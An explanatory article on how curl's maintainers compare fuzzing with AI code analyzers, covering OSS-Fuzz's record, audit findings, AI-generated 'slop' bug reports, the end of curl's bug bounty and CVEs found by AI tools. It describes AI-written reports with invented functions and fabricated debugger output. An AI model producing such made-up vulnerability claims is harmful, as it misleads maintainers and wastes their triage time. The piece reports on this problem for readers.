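# How curl's Daniel Stenberg and other open-source maintainers judge AI-found vulnerabilities against fuzzing

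## How curl is fuzzed and what fuzzing has found

curl is a free, open-source program for moving data over a network. People type `curl` and a web address to fetch a page or send a file, and other programs do the same through libcurl, the library underneath. Daniel Stenberg leads the project and writes about it on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. In daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) he counts thirty billion installations and hundreds of thousands of lines of source code. The code is in C, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory themselves and lets them get it wrong. Seven long-time maintainers, Stenberg among them, made up curl's security team in September 2025. Since 2017 Google has fuzzed curl without pause, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones make it misbehave. More recently people have also pointed AI analyzers at it, tools that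 use large language models to read source code and report suspected mistakes. So the maintainers can compare the two methods on the same code.

### From a report to a CVE

Any mistake in the code is a bug, but a bug is a vulnerability only if an attacker could use it to harm users. A vulnerability gets a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue that companies and Linux distributions use to learn what they must patch.

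Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, described how a report travels. It arrives on HackerOne, a website where outsiders can tell a project about a flaw in private. Someone on the team replies within an hour on average. Then comes triage, the work of deciding whether the report is true, whether it describes a vulnerability and how severe that vulnerability is. Triage takes anything from hours to several days and usually occupies several people. At that time three or four reports came in each week. The team dismissed most of them, moved the plain bugs to the public bug tracker and accepted a small fraction. (For about a month in early 2026 curl took its reports on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called that a mistake and went back to HackerOne.)

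The team assigns each vulnerability one of four severity levels defined in curl's disclosure policy. A LOW problem is very hard or unlikely to trigger, perhaps because it needs a rare option or exact timing. A MEDIUM problem is easier to trigger but usually becomes serious only if something else happens first. A HIGH problem is serious in itself and not hard to exploit. A CRITICAL problem lets a remote attacker without a login easily take over a machine that runs curl in a common configuration.

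curl rarely uses the upper half of that scale. By late 2026 its table of published vulnerabilities had reached number 239. Only three entries since the start of 2021 are rated HIGH, and the last CRITICAL one dates from 2013. The LOW ones still take work. Stenberg explains in a post in daniel.haxx.se's *Category Archives* that the team has discussed dismissing them, but that the CVE program has an appeals process, and if curl doesn't assign a CVE number to a real vulnerability, someone else will.

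A flaw's severity also determines whether the public can see it before a fix is released. Under the policy in force in late 2026, the team asks reporters to post LOW and MEDIUM issues openly on GitHub. HIGH and CRITICAL issues stay private, and their fixes enter the public code no more than 48 hours before the release. Such a flaw can also change the release date. In October 2026, curl shipped a version a few weeks early because of one report, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

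The team then writes an advisory that describes the mistake, its effects and the versions that contain it, and credits the finder. curl can issue its own CVE numbers, so it assigns one. It warns the Linux distributions up to a week before the release and publishes everything on release day. Since early 2026, curl has not paid finders.

### How a fuzzer gets to a bug

curl can fetch every file on an FTP server whose name fits a pattern such as `report[0-9].txt`, where the brackets hold a set of allowed characters. In 2017 the code that reads these patterns had a flaw, which OSV's *CURL-CVE-2017-8817* records with OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, as the finder. If the pattern ended with an opening bracket, the code missed the end of the text and went on reading whatever lay next in memory. A malicious server could set this off by redirecting an application to an address with such a pattern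 in it.

Suppose a fuzzer starts with the valid pattern above as its seed. It makes copies of the seed, each with a small random mutation, such as a changed byte, a missing stretch, or a piece of some other input. It runs the code on every copy, and counters compiled into the test build record which parts of the code each run reaches. When an input reaches a part that no earlier input did, the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it further. It discards most of the others.

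This feedback makes coverage-guided fuzzing far better than blind guessing. If a parser checks for the letters F, T and P one after another, random bytes get all three right about once in 256³ tries, or roughly 17 million. A fuzzer that keeps every input that gets one letter further needs about 256 tries per letter, or 768 in all, if it always changes the right byte. In practice it also changes other bytes, so it needs more tries than that, but still far fewer than 17 million.

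At some point a mutation cuts the pattern off at `report[`. In an ordinary build, nothing visible would probably happen, since a program that reads a byte too far usually gets a meaningless byte and carries on. Fuzzers therefore use a test build with a sanitizer, a check that stops the program when it makes this kind of error. One sanitizer, AddressSanitizer, surrounds each block of memory with forbidden zones and halts the program when the code touches one. The fuzzer treats the halt as a crash and saves the input. It then minimizes the test case, removing pieces as long as the crash still happens, until little more than the bracket is left.

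This fuzzing requires a harness, a small program that turns the fuzzer's bytes into calls to the code under test. People write the harness by hand. If the harness never turns on an option, the fuzzer can't test the code that option enables, however long it runs.

### OSS-Fuzz's record on curl

OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, adopted curl on July 1, 2017. In June, Abhishek Arya of Google had commented in the discussion of the integration code submitted by freddyb (2017) that the curl fuzzer had found nothing interesting and that the target might need improvement. That autumn Max Dymond, now on curl's security team, reworked the harness to test protocols and options more deeply, and the fuzzer began finding bugs.

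In *5 years on OSS-Fuzz* (2022), Stenberg counted six CVEs that credited OSS-Fuzz at least in part, all registered in 2017 and 2018. The project had also fixed at least 36 other bugs that did not merit a CVE. One of the six CVEs was the bracket flaw. Another involved RTSP, a protocol for controlling media streams. curl's *RTSP bad headers buffer over-read* (2018) explains that if curl found no headers in a server's reply, it could leave a pointer in the wrong place and later read past the end of a buffer. A notice reposted by LinuxBot (2018) credits that discovery to OSS-Fuzz, "assisted by Max Dymond".

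Stenberg seems to most like how little work OSS-Fuzz requires of the project. Google runs the servers and automatically fetches the newest curl code. When something crashes, a selected group of curl developers gets an email and a private bug report, which becomes public after 90 days. The report contains the chain of function calls that led to the crash and a minimized test case, often smaller than a hundred bytes. OSS-Fuzz's *osv-2017-8* (2021), a typical record, gives the type of error (a read of one byte beyond a block of memory), the function where it happened, and the ranges of code changes that introduced and fixed the bug.

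Stenberg called the number of false positives remarkably low. The test case is a large part of the reason, because a developer can run the small file on a local build and check whether it causes the same crash. That settles whether the bug exists, so developers only have to work out whether an attacker could use it.

In 2020 Google added CIFuzz, which fuzzes each proposed code change for a limited time before the maintainers merge it and catches the most obvious mistakes. By 2022 OSS-Fuzz rarely reported problems in curl, and those it did report were in unreleased code. Stenberg wrote that the number of CVEs had "seemingly stopped at 6".

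It doesn't appear to have changed much since. In slides he presented in 2026, Stenberg described OSS-Fuzz as "flatlined the last several years", with a handful of alarms in the last year. The six newest curl vulnerability records from April 2026 all credit people as the finders.

Six is a small share of the roughly 170 vulnerabilities that curl has published since OSS-Fuzz arrived, going by the numbering of the project's list. But CVE counts understate what fuzzing achieves, because of two rules in curl's policy. First, a flaw in unreleased code never counts as a vulnerability, so when a fuzzer catches a mistake before release, which is the best it can do, the project fixes it without a CVE. Second, fuzzers produce crashes, and the team usually treats a crash with no worse effect as a plain bug, since a malicious server can already do similar harm by stalling or by sending enormous amounts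 of data.

Still, a flat line could mean either that curl has few bugs left of the kind fuzzing finds, or that the fuzzer has already reached all the code it can.

There are also mistakes that no memory check can detect. The six records from April 2026 all concern credentials or connections that end up in the wrong place. In one, libcurl passes a login meant for one proxy (a server that relays traffic) to another. Nothing crashes and no code touches forbidden memory, so a sanitizer would not detect the flaw. A fuzzer could find it only if somebody had written a check for that rule into the harness. This category is sizable. curl's list marks the vulnerabilities that would probably not have happened in a memory-safe language, and 21 of the 43 rated HIGH or CRITICAL since 2000 lack the mark.

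### Code the harness did not reach

The best evidence of what the fuzzer was missing comes from late 2022, when the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund hired the security company Trail of Bits to audit curl and, as part of the audit, measure and improve its fuzzing. The auditors found in OSS-Fuzz's coverage report for September 28, 2022 that the fuzzer had run very little of the code in some source files, including some that perform security functions.

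The worst figure they give is for the file that handles HSTS, a header by which a website tells its visitors to use only encrypted connections from then on. After more than five years of non-stop fuzzing, its line coverage was 4.46%. In other words, no input had ever run about 95 of every 100 lines. Trail of Bits, in *How we applied advanced fuzzing techniques to cURL*, traced this to three causes:

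1. None of the seeds contained the header, so the fuzzer would have had to assemble its name by trial and error.
2. The harness never set the option that turns HSTS on.
3. The HSTS standard tells programs to ignore the header on an unencrypted connection, and the harness never made any other kind.

Either the second or the third alone would have kept most of the file out of reach, however long the fuzzer ran. Trail of Bits made small fixes. It added seeds with the header, switched the option on, and gave test builds of curl a setting that accepts the header without encryption. By January 29, 2024, line coverage had doubled for the file and grown nearly fivefold for a neighbouring file, which is for a header called Alt-Svc. If the doubling is measured from the September 2022 figure, though, it only brings HSTS coverage to about 9%.

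A joke during the audit revealed a second gap, when somebody asked whether anyone had tried `curl AAAAAAAAAA…` yet. Nobody had, at least not systematically, because the harness called libcurl and skipped the command line. *cURL audit* describes how Trail of Bits then fuzzed curl's command-line arguments with AFL++ and AddressSanitizer. AFL++ is the successor to AFL, a well-known fuzzer whose creator had written that fuzzing a program's command-line arguments was "just not horribly useful in practice". The auditors gave AFL++ a list of curl's options taken from the manual and redirected all connections to a dummy server on the same machine. They ran it for a month on 32 processor cores, and most of the bugs appeared in the first few hours.

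Two of them became CVEs. In CVE-2022-42915, curl freed the same memory twice when it used a proxy with certain old protocols, and the command `curl -x 0:80 dict://0` could trigger it. In CVE-2022-43552, curl kept using memory it had already freed after a proxy refused to pass on a connection. Both bugs were in libcurl, which OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing since 2017. Trail of Bits was cautious about the danger, since an attacker can exploit such bugs only by controlling what ends up in the freed memory. The first bug was not deeply hidden, since a 21-character command could trigger it, but OSS-Fuzz had been testing the library in a different way.

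In 2019 Dreik had already reported, in *extending the fuzzers*, fuzzing some of curl's internal functions directly rather than through simulated network traffic. This found three bugs in the code for looking up internet addresses over HTTPS, one of which wrote past the end of a buffer.

The third weakness Trail of Bits described is the format of the test cases. Each one is a series of records, and a record has two bytes for its type, four bytes for the length of its data, and then the data. Two bytes can hold 65,536 values, and at the time of the audit only 52 of them were valid types. So a random value is valid about once in 1,260 tries, and two random values in a row are both valid about once in 1.6 million.

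Mutating valid seeds does much better than this. If a record has a six-byte header and 100 bytes of data, changing one random byte leaves the header intact about 94% of the time, so the type stays valid. Mutations that add or remove bytes cause more trouble. Inserting one byte into the data makes the stated length one byte too short, so the harness looks for the next record one byte early and reads the wrong two bytes as its type. Trail of Bits said that the harness had to discard most mutations for reasons like this, and that this approach might never find some bugs in libcurl. The auditors recommended structure-aware fuzzing, in which the fuzzer unpacks the records, mutates their contents, and repacks them with correct lengths.

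### The harness in 2026

Those figures are now several years old, and curl's developers have kept working on the harness. ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source repositories, counted 155 changes in the year to June 2026. An automatic updater made 81 of them, and Dymond made 43. The main harness has had a separate target for each of many protocols since at least 2024, according to curl's fuzzing guide. By August 2025, three other harnesses tested internal parts of curl directly, much as Dreik had done: one for web addresses, one for data buffers, and one for the pattern matching where the bracket flaw had been. The main harness still used the record format, with the same two-byte type, in late 2025, according to a later copy of the guide.

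Fuzzing still finds bugs, though not always in curl. OSS-Fuzz compiles curl together with the libraries it depends on, so their code gets some testing too. In June 2026 the developers moved the fuzzing build to a new version of OpenSSL, the library that handles encryption, and it crashed at once. Stenberg (2026) wrote in the weekly letter *Daniel's week* of June 26 that the error was deep inside OpenSSL. It was not a security problem, and somebody else had already reported it.

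## Invented reports and the end of curl's bug bounty

OSS-Fuzz now finds so little in curl that most of the security team's work comes from people. From April 2019 to January 2026, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid anyone who reported a real vulnerability. Donations to curl funded the first rewards, which were a few hundred dollars each. Later the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies contribute to, paid roughly $500 for a LOW severity flaw, $2,500 for a MEDIUM one and almost $5,000 for a HIGH one.

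In *curl bug-bounty stats*, Stenberg called the program an astounding success after five and a half years. Of the 477 reports people had sent, the team confirmed 73, about 15%, as vulnerabilities and 92 as plain bugs. The other two thirds were mostly harmless, because the worst reports took only a few minutes to dismiss. He had first complained in January 2024 that AI made bad reports take longer to recognise.

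### "Better crap is worse"

That first complaint was a blog post with two examples. In the autumn of 2023, the day before curl was to publish a vulnerability rated HIGH, a user wrongly claimed that the code changes for it had leaked onto the internet. The user said they had used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which had mixed up details of older flaws, so the team could close the report quickly.

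The second example took most of a day to resolve. On December 28, 2023, a user with a decent reputation on HackerOne reported a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections. The report was neat and detailed and included a proposed fix. Nineteen minutes after acknowledging it, Stenberg had read the code three times and could not find the overflow. He asked where it was, got more made-up claims in reply, and closed the report that afternoon.

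Stenberg couldn't simply reject every report that sounded like a chatbot because, as he pointed out in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, people who write little English may use AI to describe a real flaw. He also expected that AI tools would eventually find vulnerabilities, and thought that even a tiny amount of human checking would greatly improve the reports he received.

In spring 2025, six years into the bounty, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, counted 520 reports, of which the team had marked only 11 as AI slop. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reposted on May 6, Stenberg announced that everyone reporting a flaw in curl would have to say whether they had used AI to find it or to write the report. Those who said yes could expect follow-up questions to prove that a thinking person was involved, and the team would instantly ban anyone who sent slop. He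 added that curl had not yet seen "a single valid security report done with AI help", though it did a few months later.

### A report taken apart

Two days earlier, curl had published one of the reports that Stenberg later used in his talks. *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025) concerned HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol, which carries many streams of data over one connection. It claimed that a malicious server could tell curl that stream 3 depended on stream 7 and stream 7 on stream 3. This loop would supposedly corrupt curl's memory, which might then let an attacker run code on the user's machine.

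The supporting material included a patch to make an existing Python library send the loop, a script for the malicious server, and another to start the attack. It also included output from GDB, a debugger that lets a developer inspect a program at the moment it crashes. The output showed the crash in a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`. One of the processor's registers held the hexadecimal value 4141414141414141, which is the letter A eight times. The server script sent long runs of the letter A, so a real memory overwrite might leave that value.

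None of the report was real. According to Stenberg's slides, *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026), the function does not exist, the crash does not happen, and somebody or something made up the debugger session and register contents. The function's name sounds right because ngtcp2 is a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3.

Stenberg told the audience at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, that finding this out took "far too much time" (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). Harry Sintonen, who had earned more from curl's bounty than anyone else, explained why such reports are slow to refute. The patches applied to imaginary code, he says in *AI Slop Is Polluting Bug Bounty Platforms with Fake Vulnerability Reports* (Gooding, 2025). When challenged, the sender referred to older or newer versions of the software and cited identifiers of code changes that did not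 exist either, so every answer gave the team something else to look up. In hindsight, at least, there were signs that the report was fake, such as the patch identifier `1a2b3c4`, which looks like a placeholder, and the crash listed under "Expected Output".

A developer can determine whether a bug reported by OSS-Fuzz exists by running the test case. The evilginx report also came with scripts, but running them without a crash would have proved little, because the sender could blame the setup or the version. To be sure, the team had to read the code and confirm that the function was missing.

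AI-written code changes had not become a similar burden for curl by early 2026, possibly because about 200 automatic test jobs check each proposed change and nobody has to look at it until it passes. No such test exists for a written claim that the code contains a flaw.

Other maintainers had the same trouble. Seth Larson, who helps triage reports for several Python projects, described a report about urllib3, a library for web requests. A scanning tool had flagged the library for using SSLv2, an old and insecure form of encryption, but the code it flagged turned SSLv2 off.

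### The cost in hours

Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that, by early July 2025, about 20% of the year's submissions to curl were AI slop and about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four of the seven people on the security team for half an hour to three hours apiece. Reports came in about twice a week on average, but eight had arrived in the week before he wrote.

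Eight reports take 12 person-hours if three people each spend half an hour on every report. If four people each spend three hours, the total is 96, which is more than two weeks of full-time work. Stenberg works on curl full time and could absorb some of this, but he wrote that his colleagues on the team might have only three hours a week for curl, so one report could take up all of that time.

By the same estimates, if one report in twenty is genuine, the team spends roughly 30 to 240 person-hours on triage to find each real vulnerability. At the earlier rate of 15%, that would have taken 10 to 80 person-hours, and in practice less, because bad reports were quicker to dismiss then. Stenberg also worried about lost sleep and the risk that a team worn down by junk reports would reject a real one.

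The slop that the team could identify does not explain the fall in quality, though. If 20 of every 100 reports were slop and 5 were genuine, removing the slop would leave 5 genuine reports in 80, or about 6%, still far below the earlier 15%. Stenberg thought many of the other bad reports also came from AI but hid it better. In his February 2026 slides, he put slop at 30 to 70% of submissions and said the exact rate was hard to assess. If the true share was 70%, removing it would leave 5 genuine reports in 30, or about 17%, close to the old level. That fits his explanation but doesn't prove it, since people were also sending worse reports of their own.

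### Why people sent them

Asking a chatbot to find a security problem and make it sound terrible takes almost no effort, and curl's bounty offered up to $10,000 for a CRITICAL flaw. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning that amount would make an invented report worth $10 on average, for a few minutes' work. Stenberg thought this was why senders labelled everything critical. Sintonen said that some organisations do pay for false reports, because paying is cheaper than hiring an expert to examine them.

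Stenberg believed that many senders honestly thought they were helping, because AI companies' marketing had convinced them that the tools worked. In January 2026, a person he had publicly ridiculed accused him, during a long exchange, of having "ruined their professional life". In his weekly letter of January 16, he called the accusation overdone, since nobody knew who was behind the alias, but he conceded that such a sender might be a teenager who had made one mistake.

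Most of his remedies were weak because a sender had so little to lose:

- The disclosure question worked for three or four reports. After that people stopped admitting that they had used AI.
- Someone whom the team banned could open a new account the next day. The same went for HackerOne's reputation score, which drops when a project closes a report as "not applicable". evilginx avoided even that penalty by closing the HTTP/3 report first.
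- Public shaming helped somewhat. Stenberg kept a public list of slop reports, and bagder, in *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, had 36 of them by November 2025, up from 21 in July.

Many people suggested charging a fee that the project would refund if the report was good. Stenberg agreed that this would probably reduce the flood of reports, but thought it hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone. Handling payments and complaints from all over the world would also take work, and some people with real findings could not pay. A reader who used curl at work had commented on his 2024 post that neither they nor their employer could make such a payment. Benjamin Piouffle of Open Collective, which runs its own bounty, was considering accepting reports only from verified researchers, but expected this to make it harder for newcomers to enter the field.

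The remaining option was to end the reward. That would make it less tempting to send whatever a chatbot produced, but might also drive away some skilled researchers. Stenberg wrote in July 2025 that if many senders sincerely believed they were helping, it was "not certain" that removing the money would stop them. The team decided to wait and see. Stenberg told curl's mailing list that month that if the bounty ended, there would be no point in staying on HackerOne.

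### The end of the bounty

The problem got worse in the second week of January 2026, when curl received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. By January 16, curl had already received twenty reports that year.

Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* announced on January 26 that the program would stop at the end of the month. It had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, up from over $90,000 for 81 the previous July. Besides the slop, Stenberg gave as reasons that reports written by people had got worse and that too many reporters argued at length that a finding was critical but would not help fix it. etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties* reported that Joshua Rogers, who hunts for bugs with AI, thought ending the bounty was a great idea.

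curl also moved briefly to GitHub at the same time, partly to make the change obvious. The team soon missed features it had taken for granted on HackerOne. GitHub emailed the full text of confidential reports, and the team could not publish rejected reports, label them as slop or discuss them out of the sender's view. On March 1 curl officially returned to HackerOne, still without paying rewards.

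### Whether ending the rewards reduced slop

Stenberg suspected that money was a big part of why curl had so much more trouble than other projects. But according to HackerOne's figures, reports to curl had risen sharply over the previous four quarters, while reports to other open-source programs that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed mostly flat or declined slightly. A bounty alone evidently doesn't cause a surge in reports. It isn't necessary for one either, since someone at Stenberg's FOSDEM talk said that their project had never paid a bounty and had still seen reports increase by 600%.

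The number of reports did fall in February. curl received only eight during its month on GitHub, compared with twenty in the first sixteen days of January. One of the eight was a real vulnerability. But Stenberg noted on February 12 that slop had already appeared in the new inbox, and he suspected that some senders hadn't found it yet. When HackerOne reopened, reports came in at once. This suggests that the change of site caused at least part of the drop.

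Ending the rewards did not keep the volume down, and by April the team was getting about twice as many reports as in 2025. But the quality had improved, and Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. When someone asked what curl had done to bring this about, the answer in a thread begun by bagder, Stenberg's username, was "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". He had already noticed signs of improvement while the bounty was still running, describing the reports as less stupid than before, though AI still made them exhaustingly long.

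Better tools are therefore probably the main cause. Ending the bounty may also have deterred some of the people who sent the worst reports, but the two effects can't be separated using the records, because both changes happened within a few months.

The rewards would probably have ended soon anyway. In spring 2026 the Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid them for years, stopped taking new submissions. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* relays HackerOne's explanation that AI was speeding up the discovery of flaws and had upset the balance between finding them and projects' capacity to fix them. As a result, Node.js, one of the projects whose reports had stayed flat, lost the funding for its own bounty, which it announced in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

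## What AI analyzers found in curl that fuzzing had not

On August 11, 2025, while curl was still dealing with AI slop reports, the team received a report from Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google built to search for unknown vulnerabilities. The flaw was real, and curl published it as CVE-2025-9086. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg called it the first report curl had received that seemed to have used AI to find a security problem accurately. He couldn't tell how much of the work people had done, and wrote that the whole exchange "felt very human".

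The findings that really impressed Stenberg came a month later from Joshua Rogers, a bug hunter who went on to welcome the end of curl's bug bounty.

### Rogers and his lists

Rogers's employer wanted an AI analyzer to help with its code reviews, so he tried out what was on the market. The products were hard to find because Google mostly returned academic papers, hobby projects and older tools that had added "AI" to their names. He found some of the new ones through Reddit posts.

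In *Hacking with AI SASTs*, Rogers compared several AI SASTs (static analyzers that look for security flaws) on deliberately vulnerable code samples. ZeroPath detected practically all of the flaws, Almanax 85% and Corgea 80%. Two other products found almost nothing. None of the companies paid him for the review or knew he would write one.

As far as Rogers could tell from outside, these products first index the code and then pick out places to examine. Some use conventional search rules, set so loosely that they flag far too much. ZeroPath also appears to go through the code function by function. A language model then examines each place, looks up related functions and traces where the data goes, and a last stage tries to remove false alarms and duplicates. Rogers had the most success when he added instructions in plain English. He told the tool to look for serious bugs of every kind, whether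 or not they were vulnerabilities, and to work out what the programmer had intended and report any code that did something else.

Rogers told Josh Bressers, who hosts a podcast on open-source security, that he uploaded curl's source code and had results about an hour later. At first he checked the findings himself and reported them one by one. An early one was a memory error in the code for using Kerberos, a login system, with FTP. It would have become a CVE, but that code had been broken since 2024, so nobody could reach the flaw. No user had complained about the breakage, so curl removed the feature. After about 15 reports on unrelated parts of the code, Stenberg asked where they were coming from, then asked for the complete output because he could judge it better than Rogers could.

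The list contained more than two hundred suspected problems. This surprised Stenberg, because curl's maintainers already used strict compiler warnings, five conventional static analyzers and OSS-Fuzz, and fixed everything they reported. He and Stefan Eissing, another maintainer, went through the list in a couple of days and merged about 50 fixes. Some of the other items were false positives, and many were small issues that the two didn't think worth changing. Rogers then sent a second list of 47 and a third of 158. Stanislav Fort of Aisle, a company that sells its own AI analyzer, sent about twenty more.

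Rogers wrote in *Retrospective* that about 20% of the findings were false positives, a figure he got from Stenberg. By then, curl had fixed around 150 of the bugs that ZeroPath detected.

Stenberg called the AI analyzers "more evolution than revolution". He saw them as the latest step in a series that began with better compiler warnings, followed by static analyzers and then fuzzing. curl normally fixes several hundred bugs per release, so another 50 or 100 did not change how the project worked. He added that he might be speaking too early.

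### Reading code instead of running it

A fuzzer can only test code compiled into the program it runs. curl runs on more than 100 operating systems and can use many different libraries, and any one build includes only a fraction of that code. An AI analyzer reads the source files directly, so it can cover all of them. Stenberg thought this was a main reason ZeroPath found so much. One bug it found affected only builds that use the encryption library rustls, in which curl failed on any file whose size was a multiple of 256 bytes. Rogers said most of the findings were in old code.

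AI analyzers can also compare the code with more things. AddressSanitizer checks whether a program obeys certain rules about memory. A language model has some knowledge of what the comments, the documentation and the published standards say the program ought to do. Here are three cases from ZeroPath's lists:

- Telnet, an old protocol for remote logins, uses the byte 255 to announce a command. A program that wants to send that byte as ordinary data must send it twice. curl didn't do this with some values that users supply, such as the terminal type, so a server could mistake part of such a value for a command.
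- In TFTP, a very simple protocol for moving files, the client must keep to the address and port from which the server first answered. curl accepted packets from anywhere and sent its next reply to whoever had sent the latest one. An attacker on the same network could therefore insert data into somebody's download.
- The standard for SMTP, the protocol for sending mail, tells programs to ignore the difference between capital and small letters in certain keywords. curl recognised a server's offer of encryption only in capitals, so it could send mail unencrypted to a server that wrote the offer in small letters.

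These bugs don't necessarily cause crashes. A person could find them by comparing the code with the standards, but as Rogers pointed out, hardly any reviewer does that for every protocol curl supports.

Knowing how other libraries behave also helps AI analyzers. The curl project disclosed a flaw in October 2026 that involved GnuTLS, an encryption library. After a delayed send, GnuTLS can report that it sent more bytes than curl gave it. curl accepted this number and could then send a malicious server memory from beyond the end of its buffer. The project credits "Luna with Claude" and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, with finding the flaw.

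An analyzer that reads code without running it has no crash to support its claims, which may be wrong. Stenberg noted that an outdated comment could cause the tool to report a bug that wasn't there. Rogers found that ZeroPath often misinterpreted macros, the abbreviations that a C compiler expands before compiling the code. Results also varied between runs, so no single run gave him everything a tool could find.

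### Logic errors and rare sequences of calls

The telnet and TFTP bugs are logic errors, meaning that curl ran as written but the code specified the wrong behavior. AI analyzers have kept finding such errors. Another TFTP flaw from October 2026, CVE-2026-92389, let a malicious server answer a download request in a way that made libcurl start uploading instead, and libcurl might then send data left over from an earlier, unrelated request. Like the misdirected logins from April 2026, this is not a memory error, so a sanitizer would not stop the program.

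CVE-2026-10536 escaped for a different reason. According to curl's *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026), where UAF stands for "use after free", three things have to happen in order:

1. An application uses a rare option to say that one HTTP/2 stream depends on another.
2. It resets the transfer, and libcurl frees some memory.
3. It closes the transfer, and libcurl tries to use the memory it has just freed.

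AddressSanitizer detects this immediately, but only if the harness sets that option and then makes the other two calls in that order. Rogers, by then working for Aisle, reported the mistake in May 2026. It had been in curl since version 7.88.0. A similar flaw followed in September. According to curl's *CVE-2026-18924*, an application had to turn on two options and then accept a file the server sent unrequested. Test builds also gave clear warnings of that flaw if anyone tried the sequence.

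Stenberg's figures roughly show how common each kind is. In the posts leading up to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he counted 81 vulnerabilities that the team had confirmed in 2026 by mid-November. A memory-safe language would most likely have prevented only 14 of them, about 17%. The 81 include reports from everyone, but he wrote that every report of the last few months had involved AI to some extent.

AddressSanitizer is built to catch memory errors, so most of the 67 others would probably have escaped curl's fuzzer even with a much better harness. The number that fuzzing could have found may still be higher or lower than 14. It could be higher because fuzzers also notice some bugs that can occur in memory-safe languages. In CVE-2026-92391, for example, an application that builds a very deeply nested message makes libcurl keep calling the same function until it runs out of stack space and crashes.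 Developers can also write checks for particular logic errors. The number could be lower because some of the 14 probably needed sequences that no harness performed. The share of memory errors is also low partly because nine years of fuzzing had already removed those it could reach.

### The scans of 2026

Stenberg estimates that in the eight to ten months before May 2026, AI analyzers led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl and probably a dozen or more CVEs. Most of these came from Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security. Stenberg also accepted an offer of access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had declined to release publicly in April because it was so good at finding security flaws. He never got access, so somebody else scanned curl with it and sent him the report on May 6.

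The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team spent several hours on them and agreed that one was a vulnerability, which it rated LOW. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about, and the team judged the fifth to be just a bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with barely any false positives.

In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing" because he saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. He acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find and that Mythos might do better on other code. In the same post, he wrote that AI analyzers in general were significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyzer.

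The Mythos report also said that it had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, and attributed this to curl's defensive coding and its long history of fuzzing and audits. But the version of curl released a week before the report arrived contained at least three, CVE-2026-10536 and two other memory errors that Aisle reported. They were among eighteen vulnerabilities, a record by Stenberg's count, that the next release fixed on June 24.

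Aisle reported six of the eighteen vulnerabilities, and three of these were logic errors. One dated from March 2001 and was the oldest vulnerability anyone had reported in curl, according to Aisle (2026). It allowed libcurl to keep using an old connection after an application had changed the certificate and private key it used to identify itself to the server.

On August 24, Stenberg posted that Mythos could not find anything more and that Codex Security showed an empty list. According to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, Aisle then ran its analyzer and had sent 29 reports by the next day. The curl team accepted six as vulnerabilities, all rated low severity. Two concerned cookies, and the other four were in code for particular encryption libraries or for the certificates they rely on. Aisle says that one of the 29 reports was a false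 positive and the other 22 were minor bugs.

Fort calls this a score of six to zero. Aisle has an obvious interest in the result, but the result is better evidence than most vendors offer, because Stenberg had announced the empty lists beforehand and his team decided what counted as a vulnerability. Aisle's analyzer was also missing flaws, so an empty list from any of these tools is weak evidence that the code has no vulnerabilities. curl had been using the analyzer since February, but the flaw that turned TFTP downloads into uploads, present since version 7.15.0, was not among the CVEs until October.

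In October, Aisle completed a full audit of curl. Stenberg put Aisle's total at 35 published CVEs, more than any other person or group had ever found: five from autumn 2025, the six from June, the six from August and eighteen in the October release. He partly credited the "skilled humans" at Aisle behind the tool's findings.

### The HTTP/2 upload flaw

The year's most serious find was CVE-2026-92392, which Luna Tong of Anthropic reported on September 15. She had found it with OSS Scanner, Anthropic's new service for scanning open-source projects with AI. The curl team confirmed the vulnerability within hours, rated it HIGH, and brought its October release forward because of it.

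HTTP/2 lets several transfers share one connection, and libcurl keeps a record of each transfer. If a malicious server broke off an upload in a particular way, libcurl could keep a pointer to that transfer's record after the application had freed it, and later use the freed memory. In the worst case, the server could run its own code on the user's machine. Stenberg called the bug one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. He also thought a successful attack very unlikely, because the user has to upload to the malicious server and the program's memory has to be laid out just right. Most attempts would only cause a crash, which is why the team did not rate the bug CRITICAL.

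AddressSanitizer can also detect this kind of error, but to trigger it, a fuzzer would have needed a harness that let the server interrupt an upload at the right moment and then had the application clean up in the right order.

The find shows how much the results depend on how and when somebody runs these tools. The mistake was in released code by September 2 at the latest, so it was probably already there on August 24, when Mythos found nothing more. None of Aisle's 29 reports described it either. The find makes "primarily marketing" look too harsh as a judgement on Anthropic's tools in general, though Stenberg was describing only one scan with one model. It isn't clearly a success for Mythos, since he didn't think Anthropic had officially said which model OSS Scanner uses.

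Aisle has found far more curl CVEs than Anthropic. But Anthropic found the first HIGH vulnerability that curl has published since 2023. A single flaw is not much to base a ranking on, and of the 45 claims that OSS Scanner sent in November, the team rated none above LOW.

### Thirty-five CVEs against six

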